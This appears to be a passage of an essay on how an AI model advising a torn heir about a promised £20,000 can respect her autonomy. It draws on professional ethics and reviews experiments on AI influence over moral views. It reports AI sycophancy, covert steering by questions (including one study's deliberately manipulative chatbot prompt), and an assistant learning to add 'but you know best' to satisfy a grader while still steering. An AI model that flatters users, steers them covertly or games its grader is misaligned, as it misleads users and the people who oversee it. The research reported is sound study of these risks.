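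But Emanuel and Emanuel also say that the informative model may be justified at a walk-in centre, where the doctor sees a patient only once and has no time to learn her values. A first conversation with an assistant is similar. The heir's conflict is a reason to explore her values, but the assistant doesn't know her and so has reason to be careful about interpreting them. It should therefore ask her a question rather than tell her what she seems to care about.

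### Whether counsellors can avoid directing

Genetic counsellors advise people on matters such as whether to take a test for an inherited disease. They have tried to make a principle of not steering clients, which they call non-directiveness. *Attitudes Towards Non-directiveness Among Medical Geneticists in Germany and Switzerland* traces the principle to the United States at the end of the 1960s, when counsellors wanted to distance themselves from eugenics and to promote patients' autonomy, which they understood mainly as non-interference.

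*The Directiveness that Dare Not Speak Its Name*, a study of Polish geneticists, describes non-directive counselling as combining full, unbiased information with an empathic relationship that helps people work towards their own decisions.

Researchers have questioned whether anyone can practise non-directive counselling fully. *Professionals' views on providing personalized recurrence risks for de novo mutations* gives several reasons for doubt. The counsellor and the client do not meet as equals, and the way a counsellor frames information can unintentionally steer a decision. Midwives and obstetricians have also reported slipping into giving direction, partly because patients asked for it.

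Trainees in *Applying and assessing the PEERS model on genetic counseling training in China* considered guidance crucial when they played patients but were reluctant to give it when they played professionals. Some said that in real clinics they gave openly directive advice, including against raising a child with a disability, because families had so little social support.

These are professionals' accounts of their own work, so they do not measure how much counsellors changed anyone's decision. They do suggest that sincerely intending to stay neutral is not enough. An assistant told to be non-directive would face the same difficulties with framing, and an heir who has wavered for three weeks would probably ask it for direction too.

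### Lawyers and their clients' objectives

American lawyers and their clients have a clearer division of labour. Under Rule 1.2 in the American Bar Association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021), a lawyer must follow the client's decisions about the objectives of the representation and consult the client about the means. In the heir's case, whether to pay is an objective, while the wording and timing of the letter are means.

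The rules also let lawyers bring up morality. Rule 2.1 requires candid advice and says that a lawyer "may" refer to moral, economic, social and political factors (quoted in the American Inns of Court's *The Lawyer as Advisor on “Other Considerations”*). The American Bar Association's *Excerpts from the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct for Lawyers* explains that "may" leaves the choice to the lawyer's judgement. A lawyer who never mentions the carer's years of work therefore doesn't break Rule 2.1.

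An adviser may have to say something unwelcome. The comment on North Dakota Courts' *Rule 2.1 Adviser* (2006) notes that legal advice often involves unpleasant facts that a client would rather not face.

A lawyer can also write the refusal without agreeing with it. The New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Rule 1.2. Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority* states that representing a client does not mean endorsing the client's moral views.

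This division of labour suits an heir who has decided, or who decides after hearing the lawyer's advice. It works less well while she is undecided, because the lawyer has no objective to pursue. The rules leave the decision to her, but they don't cover how a lawyer should help her make it.

### Where the comparison with professionals fails

Lawyers need a licence, and a disciplinary body can punish them for breaking the rules. The American Bar Association also expects personal conscience and the opinion of other lawyers to guide them. An assistant has no licence and no colleagues whose respect it could lose. Its developer can retrain it and may be liable for what it does, but there is no professional body to which a user can complain about its advice.

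In Emanuel and Emanuel's account, the doctor discusses only values related to health, which limits the damage a doctor with odd values can do. An assistant has no such boundary. The same assistant might advise the heir on her aunt's promise, her marriage and her vote in one day.

Patients can also change doctors when they dislike a doctor's values. Users can change assistants, but few know each one's moral views, and a very large number of people consult the same few models. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that giving one apparently comprehensive answer to each prompt steers users towards popular perspectives without their knowledge.

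An assistant has some advantages over a doctor. Emanuel and Emanuel complain that doctors lack the time to discuss values and that insurers do not pay them to do so. An assistant can talk with the heir for as long as she likes at almost no cost. That also makes it easy for her to keep consulting it, and Anthropic has studied what happens when people do.

### What conversations with Claude show

*Who's in Charge?*, a study of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, is the largest attempt so far to measure threats to users' autonomy. Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions do not fit those values.

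They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, which would distort her beliefs. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature when that is not her real view, which would distort her value judgement. Or it might write a public comment for her that fails to express her position, which would distort her action.

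They use "values" to mean deep principles that guide a person across situations, not passing preferences. This is closest to the endorsement account of autonomy. They also judge outcomes rather than capacities, so losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needed it to see the world accurately or live by her values. An heir who let Claude do all her thinking and ended up with a decision true to her values would not count as disempowered, though on the reasoning account she would still have lost some autonomy.

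The researchers could rarely see what users really valued, so they mainly measured the potential for distortion. A lightweight model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and left about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these on a four-level scale from none to severe. Anthropic's summary gives these approximate rates for all the conversations:

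| What the conversation might distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of moderate or severe potential of any topic, at 8% in the paper and 9.5% in a chart in Anthropic's summary. In the paper, the rate was about 5% each for healthcare and society. In the chart, it was about 3% for legal and government matters and 1.2% for business and finance. A message about an aunt's promise and an unpaid carer could fall under relationships, law or both.

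Users usually invited the influence. When their value judgements were at risk, they asked questions such as "am I wrong?" and seldom disputed the answer. When their actions were at risk, Claude most often wrote a complete script, usually for a message to someone in the user's life. Anthropic describes this as people voluntarily giving up their judgement and Claude obliging. If respecting autonomy meant only not interfering, there would be little to criticise in most of these conversations.

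Risk was higher among users who treated Claude as an authority, were attached to it, depended on it or were going through a crisis. The heir has recently lost her aunt, so an assistant should not assume that she will push back as she normally would.

#### Responses that protect the user

The study's rating guide also describes a safe response, in which the assistant asks what matters to the user, offers several perspectives without choosing one, and lets her work out her own position. In one example, a user can't decide whether to confront a friend, and the assistant asks what worries her most about doing so and what matters most to her in the friendship.

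The guide separates advice that applies a user's values from advice that adds new ones. "Take the job because you said you value stability" applies a value she has stated, while "Take the job because it pays more" adds the assumption that money should come first. In the heir's case, "You said your family keeps its word, so I would pay" applies a stated value, and "Promises matter more than money, so pay" adds a new one.

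Under this guide, writing a personal message that involves the user's values, without substantial input from her, has moderate potential to distort her actions. The heir's request is a borderline case because she has told the assistant what the letter should say but not why. A single, very confident verdict can also have moderate potential if the stakes are high. The guide treats financial decisions above $10,000 as high-stakes, so "You should pay her the £20,000" might reach the moderate level by itself.

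Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an AI that substitutes its own judgement risks disempowering them, even if it means well. That supports the interpretive model over the deliberative one, and Emanuel and Emanuel would probably object. An heir who hears a firm opinion, argues with it and rejects it may understand her values better than one who has only answered questions. The guide partly allows for this, since it treats a user's disagreement as a sign that she is still thinking for herself.

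#### How users rated these conversations

In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted a false belief, perhaps because they did not know it was false.

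A refusal that relieved the heir tonight might therefore earn a better rating than a question that kept her thinking. Ratings can also fail to show whether people feel in control. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) found a medium-to-large gap between users' satisfaction with chatbots and their sense of control (effect size 0.72). It suggests that corrections should have predictable and lasting effects. For instance, if the heir says the letter must not mention her aunt's wishes, they should not reappear in later drafts.

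These ratings matter because developers use human preferences to train assistants. A preference model learns to predict which answers people will like, and developers use its scores as a reward in training. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not make disempowering answers much more or less common.

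Moderate or severe potential became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why. People may have become more willing to discuss personal problems with Claude, or different people may have started rating conversations.

#### The limits of transcripts

The study missed any regret that users did not mention in the same conversation. It covered only one company's assistant, and a model from that company did the rating.

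On 50 conversations that a human also rated, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the same level as the human 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is good enough for a broad picture, but the rates above depend a good deal on the difference between mild and moderate. In a test on rated conversations, the initial filter also removed about 12% of those rated moderate or severe.

In the experiment with the preference model, the grader sometimes gave different verdicts on otherwise identical advice because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". An assistant trained to satisfy a grader like this might learn to add the phrase while steering people just as much. Controlled experiments are needed to find out whether the heir could tell such an assistant from one that steered her less, since transcripts can't show what she would have decided without the assistant.

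### The carer's claim

Respecting the heir's autonomy means leaving the decision to her, but she can still decide wrongly. If the promise binds her, she wrongs the carer by refusing to honour it, even if she chooses freely and thoughtfully.

Mill allowed society to restrict people's freedom to prevent harm to others, but that exception does not help the assistant much here. Keeping the money harms the carer only if the heir owes it; otherwise she is just declining to make a gift. Before overriding her on the carer's behalf, the assistant would have to decide whether she owes the money, which she could not decide herself.

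The endorsement account protects the carer even less, because someone can reflect at length and wholeheartedly endorse being mean. The reasoning account protects the carer better, because anyone working out which aims are worth having needs to consider what they owe to others. Leaving the carer out would therefore make the heir's reasoning worse.

The professions also consider the interests of people other than the client or patient. Emanuel and Emanuel note that doctors urge patients with HIV to practise safer sex for the sake of their partners, and that the interpretive model cannot explain this. *The Directiveness that Dare Not Speak Its Name* reports that critics of non-directive counselling question moral neutrality when other people's welfare is at stake. Lawyers must deal honestly with the other side and may not use legal procedures to harass or intimidate anyone.

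According to the American Bar Association, a further reason lawyers can usually concentrate on their own clients is that, when the opposing party is well represented, a lawyer can argue zealously for one side and still assume that justice is being done. But the carer may have no lawyer, and no legal claim for one to pursue. That weakens the excuse for ignoring her and gives the assistant good reason to mention her position at least once, even if the heir has not asked about it.

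The carer's claim also limits what the assistant should write. The letter should be honest and should not threaten her with legal costs to keep her quiet. If the answer is no, the letter should make that clear so that she can plan without the £20,000.

None of this entitles the assistant to refuse the heir's request or to change her answer. The assistant could refuse if she had found a valid later will leaving the money to the carer and wanted a letter denying that it existed. The money would not be hers to withhold, and writing the letter would help her deceive the carer out of it.

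The assistant can also wrong the carer by what it tells the heir about her. Sharma and colleagues found that the moral verdicts from Claude that put users' value judgements at risk were most often about other people in the users' lives. Claude called some of those people "toxic" or "manipulative" after hearing only one side. If the heir writes that the carer never mentioned the promise until after the funeral, and asks whether the carer is manipulating her, the assistant should reply that it can't tell. The carer may have invented the promise, or she may have thought it indecent to bring up money while the aunt was dying, and the heir could ask her about it.

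## How far assistants change users' moral views unnoticed

Nobody can know what the heir would have decided without an assistant. But researchers can randomly assign people to different assistants, or to none, and compare what they think afterwards. Most such experiments on moral questions have found that assistants change people's views, often by more than people realise. But one from November 2026 found no clear effect on what people did with real money.

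### Persuasion, manipulation and unintended influence

Hidden influence, which the heir doesn't notice or can't trace, can be ordinary. She might tell her sister that she slept on it and woke up sure, when she had made up her mind the night before because of a phrase in the draft.

The assistant persuades her if it openly gives her a reason she can examine and reject, such as "Your aunt could have changed her will and didn't." It manipulates her if it aims to make her refuse and uses means she would object to if she saw them, such as asking only about things that make the carer look greedy. It might also ask those same questions without any aim, because similar questions were common in its training data, and this unintended influence would be just as strong.

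A test for bad influence therefore shouldn't depend on the assistant's intent. One proposal is to ask whether a message moves a person away from how she would reason under conditions she endorses. The heir might want to be rested, know the facts, have heard both sides and be under no pressure to answer tonight. A message fails the test if it takes her further from the view she would reach in that state, even if every sentence in it is true, and passes if it brings her closer, even if she barely noticed it.

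Christiano suggested a measure like this in an online discussion with Dai about protecting people from messages that other people's AIs write to sway them. Dai asked how an AI could compute it.

Christiano answered that recognising a manipulative message should take about as much skill as producing one. Suppose the carer's assistant generates 50 letters and sends the one most likely to make the heir pay. If the heir's assistant is equally capable, it could predict that effect too. It could point out the error in the letter, or treat what she says after reading it as weaker evidence of what she would think on reflection. If several letters pushed her the same way, that pattern would also suggest manipulation.

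Dai had in mind a harder case, in which someone has optimised a normal-seeming conversation about what is right to reach one conclusion. The conversation might rest on a philosophical mistake that neither the person nor her assistant can detect. Christiano acknowledged that nobody has defined the ideal process of reasoning, and that people probably do it together rather than alone. The defending assistant also sees only the letter that arrived, not the 49 that the sender rejected, so it may be unable to tell whether the letter is slanted or just well argued.

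Dai also saw a danger in overprotective assistants. If they flagged every opinion they hadn't expected a person to hold, people's moral views could develop only in ways the assistants had predicted. An heir who suddenly decided to give the carer £40,000 might get a warning that somebody had been manipulating her.

Nobody can compute what views a person would reach through careful thought, so researchers use a cruder test and check whether people's views depend on which assistant they were randomly assigned. If one group ends up stricter than another because of the assignment, at least one of them has probably not reached the views it would have reached through careful thought. Researchers also have to check whether people noticed the influence, and not all of them have done this well.

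### ChatGPT and the trolley problem

Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, 2023). Sometimes it argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They then showed each of 1,851 US residents one of its answers and asked them to judge one of two versions of the trolley problem. In one version, someone can divert a runaway trolley from a track where it will kill five people to a track where it will kill one. In the other, someone can stop it by pushing a stranger off a bridge.

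In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) analysed the 767 people who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. In the bridge version of the trolley problem, the advice changed the majority verdict. When ChatGPT had argued for the sacrifice, 63% thought it right to push the stranger, compared with 25% when it had argued against. When the same text was attributed to a "moral advisor", the figures were 72% and 17%.

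The 2023 experiment also asked participants whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice, and 80% said yes. Only 67% thought that other participants would have. When participants guessed what they would have thought without the advice, their guesses still leaned towards it. If they had been able to discount the advice, their guesses should have been similar whichever advice they had read. Participants therefore misjudged the effect of the advice, even though they knew that they had received it and what it was.

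In a follow-up with 1,269 people, the researchers removed ChatGPT's arguments and left only its verdict. The verdict alone influenced people as much as the verdict with arguments. With arguments, 70% approved of pushing the stranger when ChatGPT advised it and 27% when ChatGPT advised against it. Without arguments, the figures were 77% and 23%. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people find moral dilemmas uncomfortable and welcome any way out, as the heir might after three weeks of going back and forth.

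In two studies with 1,925 people, Ikeda (2024, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*) found that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's. The advice hardly changed some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions. People who were more afraid of being wrong followed both kinds of adviser more, but their trust in AI made no difference. This is worrying for people who consult an assistant because they can't decide.

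These experiments are now mostly of historical interest. Krügel's participants read a transcript about strangers on a railway and didn't chat with anyone. They all received advice, so the results compare the effects of opposite recommendations but don't measure the effect of having an adviser. By the time of the 2025 paper, ChatGPT recognised the trolley problem and no longer took a side.

### Steering by questions and by principles

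An assistant can also change people's moral views without recommending anything. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues had 53 people in Hong Kong rate eight mildly immoral events, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a scale from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, the person talked for five minutes with a chatbot built on ByteDance's Doubao model. In four conversations the chatbot discussed the event, and in the other four it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs.

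The chatbot's instructions described it as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position", but also told it which way to push each person's rating. If someone's first rating was above 5, it was to bring up mitigating factors, such as pressure on the wrongdoer or harm that could be undone. If the rating was below 5, it was to bring up lasting harm and neglected duties. It had to do this through questions and comparisons, without ever revealing the direction. In the heir's case, it might ask, "Would you see it differently if your aunt had paid her well?"

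| Average rating of immorality | Before | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot pushed for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Harmless chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Researchers often express such shifts as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Teng and colleagues report values between 0.74 and 1.58 for shifts measured right after the conversations. The effect was mostly confined to the judgement the chatbot had targeted. Views on how severely to punish the wrongdoer changed only a little and less consistently.

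The study is small. People in the control conversations didn't discuss the event, so part of the shift might come from thinking about it for five minutes with anyone. The chatbot also always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift when people give them a second time. Teng and colleagues found no such drift over five minutes. Over the following two weeks, however, high ratings in the control condition also fell, so some of the lasting leniency might have appeared without any persuasion.

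People rated the steering chatbot and the harmless one as equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that they were unaware of the influence. This evidence is indirect, because a person can notice that a chatbot has an agenda and still like it.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested a different kind of slant. They instructed one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules and another to reason as a utilitarian, from the greatest overall benefit. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas three times: alone, a week later after discussing each with one of the chatbots, and alone again two weeks after that. A harmful act did more good than harm overall in only half of the dilemmas, so the researchers could compare answers to measure separately how much each person cared about avoiding harmful acts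 and about getting the best outcome.

Each chatbot strengthened the tendency it argued from and left the other about the same. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by a *d* of 0.90 in attachment to rules and 0.98 in attachment to outcomes. Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73, which is still substantial for a single session.

In the second study, 274 Americans then assessed 11 policies that the chatbots had never mentioned, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination and the death penalty. The rule-based chatbot made people more attached to rules, which was associated with less willingness to vote for any of the 11. Lyu and colleagues think that people who focus on rules are warier of actively causing harm and so prefer to leave the law as it is. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect, perhaps because people who care about outcomes can still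 disagree about what the outcomes will be. The researchers didn't vary attachment to rules on its own, so its link with voting is only a correlation. Still, an assistant that habitually talks about duties could apparently affect users' decisions on issues it never discusses.

### Writing with a biased assistant

The heir asked for help with a letter, so experiments on writing are especially relevant to her. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, that Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published in *Science Advances*. Participants wrote a short essay in an application that offered to complete their sentences, a couple of dozen words at a time. The researchers had set the suggestions to favour one side.

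In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Those who received suggestions from GPT-3.5 in favour of testing ended up nearly half a point closer to that view, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote without help. About 30% of the people who received suggestions never accepted one, but their views shifted too. Another group read the AI's arguments as a fixed list before writing. This had a weaker effect, so the shift wasn't simply due to new information.

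The second experiment used GPT-4 and topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for people with criminal convictions. The researchers had recorded the 1,097 participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could see individual views move towards the AI's side. The views of people who wrote without suggestions didn't move. Most people who received suggestions called the AI reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced their thinking.

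The researchers also warned some people about the bias beforehand and told others about it afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift.

It is unclear why writing has this effect. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or have the suggested arguments fresh in their minds. The researchers measured opinions soon after the writing task, so we don't know whether the shift lasted. They also deliberately slanted the assistant's suggestions, whereas the heir's assistant would be completing a letter whose direction she chose. But she chose it while in doubt, and after polishing three drafts of a refusal, she may believe in it more than she did when she asked for help.

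### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. Across several kinds of question, the models did so 49% more often than people did. One set came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where other members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

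Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had set the chatbot either to side with the user about as often as commercial models do, or to disapprove.

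| Difference that endorsement made, on seven-point scales | Imagined quarrels | Real quarrels |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +1.5 to +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.0 to −1.5 | −0.5 |

Some participants also wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement. If letters to carers work the same way, an assistant that takes the heir's side might change her tone even in a letter she writes herself.

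People rated the endorsing replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. They often called it "objective" or "fair", and those who thought their adviser was objective were more strongly affected. The endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person (in the heir's case, the carer) or consider that person's view, which may partly explain their effect.

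Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, so their experiments can't show how much of the gap came from each. They also found that people often took neutral replies as approval. They measured what people said they would do and did not check whether anybody apologised.

### An experiment with real donations

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and had them decide how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some decided alone. The experiment involved 572 people, including those who served as advisers.

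People rated the AI as much more convincing than the human advisers (*d* = 0.91), more rational (0.98) and more trustworthy (0.92). It wrote about eight times as many words, gave more facts about the charity and justified its suggestions more often. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

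That doesn't show that the AI had no effect. People who talked to it gave £4.60 less on average than people who decided alone, and the data are compatible with anything from about £10 less to about £1 more. Maier and colleagues call the evidence for no difference between these groups weak. The evidence for no difference between the AI and the human advisers is stronger.

The AI's advice also changed to suit the person it was talking to. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the entire £97 to charity all 20 times. When it suggested a figure in conversation, the average was £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90. It affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged anyone.

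The human comparison is a useful check on Cheng and colleagues, whose human baseline came largely from Reddit, where people like to argue. Against ordinary people chatting under the same conditions, the AI was still the more agreeable adviser. (Only 64% of the people who had a human adviser believed it was human, but the donation results were the same for them alone.)

### What could reconcile the findings

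Some of these experiments measured what people said, and others measured what they did. Some used an AI with a built-in aim, and some participants had already made up their minds.

| Experiment | What the AI was set up to do | What it moved |
|---|---|---|
| Krügel and colleagues | Nothing; the researchers chose answers that took a side | Moral verdicts |
| Teng and colleagues | Push ratings up or down, covertly | Moral ratings, but hardly punishment |
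| Lyu and colleagues | Argue from one moral theory | Moral verdicts |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Suggest text for one side | Political opinions |
| Cheng and colleagues | Endorse or criticise the user | Sense of being right; intention to make amends |
| Maier and colleagues | Discuss the donation | No clear change in donations |

Views may be easier to shift than actions, since changing a rating from 7 to 6 is free and donating costs money. But an AI can also change what people do with their money. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to donate from a £1 bonus, using information about how much good the money would do. It raised 14.7 percentage points more of the bonus than professional canvassers did. People gave away real money, though the sum was tiny compared with £97 or £20,000.

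The built-in aim is probably the more important difference. Both experiments involved a capable model, a chat and a charity. One model was told to raise money and did so, while the other was told only to discuss the decision and drifted towards what the person already had in mind. If an AI has no such aim and agrees with everybody, there is no reason to expect the average view to shift. Suppose one heir leans towards paying and another towards refusing. An assistant that encourages both leaves their average view unchanged but makes each less likely to reconsider.

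Maier and colleagues' results offer only limited support for that last possibility. People who had talked to the AI were more confident in their decision on average than those without advice (82.7 against 78.7), but the difference was not statistically significant. It is in the direction one would expect if agreement made people surer, and a larger experiment might show whether the effect is real.

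How settled people's views were may also matter. Maier and colleagues asked everyone in the advice groups for a provisional figure before the chat, which the heir couldn't have given, and that figure strongly predicted the final one. Ikeda's finding about people who fear being wrong also suggests that undecided people are easier to influence. But stating a view offers little protection against an AI that is trying to change it, since Teng and colleagues' participants had rated each event minutes before the chatbot shifted their ratings.

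None of these experiments matches the heir's situation, in which a person who is torn asks an ordinary assistant for help with something she will actually do. If their results extend to her case, an assistant with no agenda seems unlikely to talk her out of a firm decision. It could more easily strengthen whatever leaning she brought to the chat. Sharma and colleagues found that users seldom dispute Claude's moral verdicts, which suggests that she wouldn't resist much.

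### Where influence can hide in each option

**Carrying out the request** can influence a user unnoticed because it implies agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues explain in a 2025 preprint that if a user writes "I think X. What should I do?" and the assistant offers suggestions without questioning X, the user can take that as support for X. The heir who asks for a refusal and gets a well-written one may feel that a sensible third party saw nothing wrong with it. The experiments on writing suggest that the drafting itself could then strengthen her view. Mentioning her doubt below the letter would at least dispel the impression that the assistant agrees.

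**Hedging** hides the assistant's influence in its guesses about the user's credences. If it assumes 0.4 for the promise view when the heir would have said 0.6, nothing in the letter reveals the difference. The guess could also become true. Lyu and colleagues' participants moved towards the theory that their chatbot reasoned from, so an assistant that habitually gave little weight to promises might, over many conversations, lower her credence to the figure it had assumed. If the assistant openly offers a compromise, she can correct the guess.

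**Asking questions** lets an assistant influence the user unnoticed, through which questions it chooses and how it words them. The user supplies the answers herself and can't easily see which questions the assistant left out. Teng and colleagues' chatbot worked largely this way. Their prompt is also a warning for developers, because most of it reads like good practice. It tells the chatbot to be respectful, restate the user's reasons before adding a new perspective, and admit uncertainty. Without the few lines about which way to steer the user, it would pass for the prompt of a decent Socratic assistant.

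An assistant that **lays out the considerations** can influence the user unnoticed through their order and emphasis. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people judged four Amazon products after reading an AI summary of the reviews and some of the reviews themselves. The summary had more influence when people read it first, and negative summaries had more influence than positive ones. People said the customers' reviews had helped them more than the summary, and they often underestimated the summary's effect. The study tested judgments about products, not moral questions, but if a list of considerations about a dead aunt's promise opens with the carer's years of work, that point might gain a similar advantage.

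A list still has advantages. Williams-Ceci's fixed list of arguments moved people less than suggestions that appeared as they typed, even though all its arguments favoured one side. The heir can also reread a list, notice that it gives three points for the carer and two for her, or show it to her sister, none of which she can do with a question the assistant never asked.

**A recommendation** is the easiest influence to see and one of the strongest. The heir will know that the assistant told her to pay. But Krügel's participants also knew what their adviser had told them, and most still thought they would have reached the same view alone. A person who has seen the advice can trace a change in her view to it, if she thinks to look, but she can't tell from the advice alone how large the change was.

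On this evidence, silent hedging carries the greatest risk of influencing the heir without her noticing, because it gives her nothing to inspect. Questions and uncommented drafts come next. A list of both sides, or a recommendation with its reasons, gives her the best chance of working out whether and how her view changed, although the recommendation may well change it more.

### Remedies

| Remedy | Has anyone tested it? | Result |
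|---|---|---|
| Saying that the advice comes from an AI | Yes, on moral dilemmas and quarrels | Little or no reduction in influence |
| Warning people about bias | Yes, on political opinions | No reduction |
| Stating the assistant's own leaning | Only indirectly, with bare verdicts | The verdict itself moved people |
| Varying the order | Yes, but on products | Order changed how much people relied on the AI |
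| Asking for the user's view first | Only as part of other experiments | Mixed |

Telling users that they are talking to an AI is the safeguard with the most evidence against it. Besides the trolley experiments, there is a study by Cheng and colleagues, who told some people that a reply came from an AI and others that the same reply came from a person. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but its endorsement changed their sense of being right just as much. Disclosure is still worthwhile because the heir has a right to know what she is talking to, but she shouldn't expect that knowledge to protect her.

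An assistant can make a more specific disclosure by stating its leaning. If it says "I lean slightly towards paying, so check whether I've been fair to the other side", the heir knows which way to correct, which they wouldn't know from a general notice that AI can be biased. But Krügel's second experiment suggests that the stated leaning would itself work as advice, even with no argument behind it. The failed warnings are also discouraging, because people were influenced by a bias even after being warned about it. Stating a leaning makes most sense when the assistant has one that is likely to show in its answer. If it has none, it would be better not to invent one for the sake of openness.

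Randomizing the order of considerations evens out the advantage of coming first, but only across many users. With a single heir, the assistant could offer to present the case again in reverse order, or ask her which consideration she would have put first.

An assistant can still change a user's view after asking for it first. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed and almost never when it agreed. These were quick judgements about faces, and people might hold moral views more firmly.

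The larger problem is that a stated view gives the assistant something to agree with. Teng's chatbot used people's first ratings to decide which way to push them, and an ordinary assistant may use a user's stated view to decide what to endorse. The heir could avoid this by writing down which way she leans, and why, and not showing this to the assistant until she has read its answer. She would then have a record of her view, and the assistant could not have tailored its answer to agree or argue with it.

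Developers, unlike the heir or a defending assistant, can look at the other answers the assistant might have given. They could send it her message a thousand times with identical facts, half with "I'm leaning towards refusing" and half with "I'm leaning towards paying", and compare the replies. If the considerations it raises favour whichever side she leans towards, the assistant is echoing her. If they favour the same side whichever way she leans, it has a slant of its own, which may or may not be justified. Developers would need to test whole conversations, because the model that gave all £97 to charity when asked directly suggested giving far less in conversation.

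The heir can run a small version of this test herself by starting a fresh conversation, saying that she has nearly decided to pay, and asking for a letter offering the £20,000. This follows Krügel and colleagues' recommendation to ask a chatbot for alternative arguments. If the new reply presents paying as being as reasonable as the first reply made refusing seem, neither is much evidence about what she owes.
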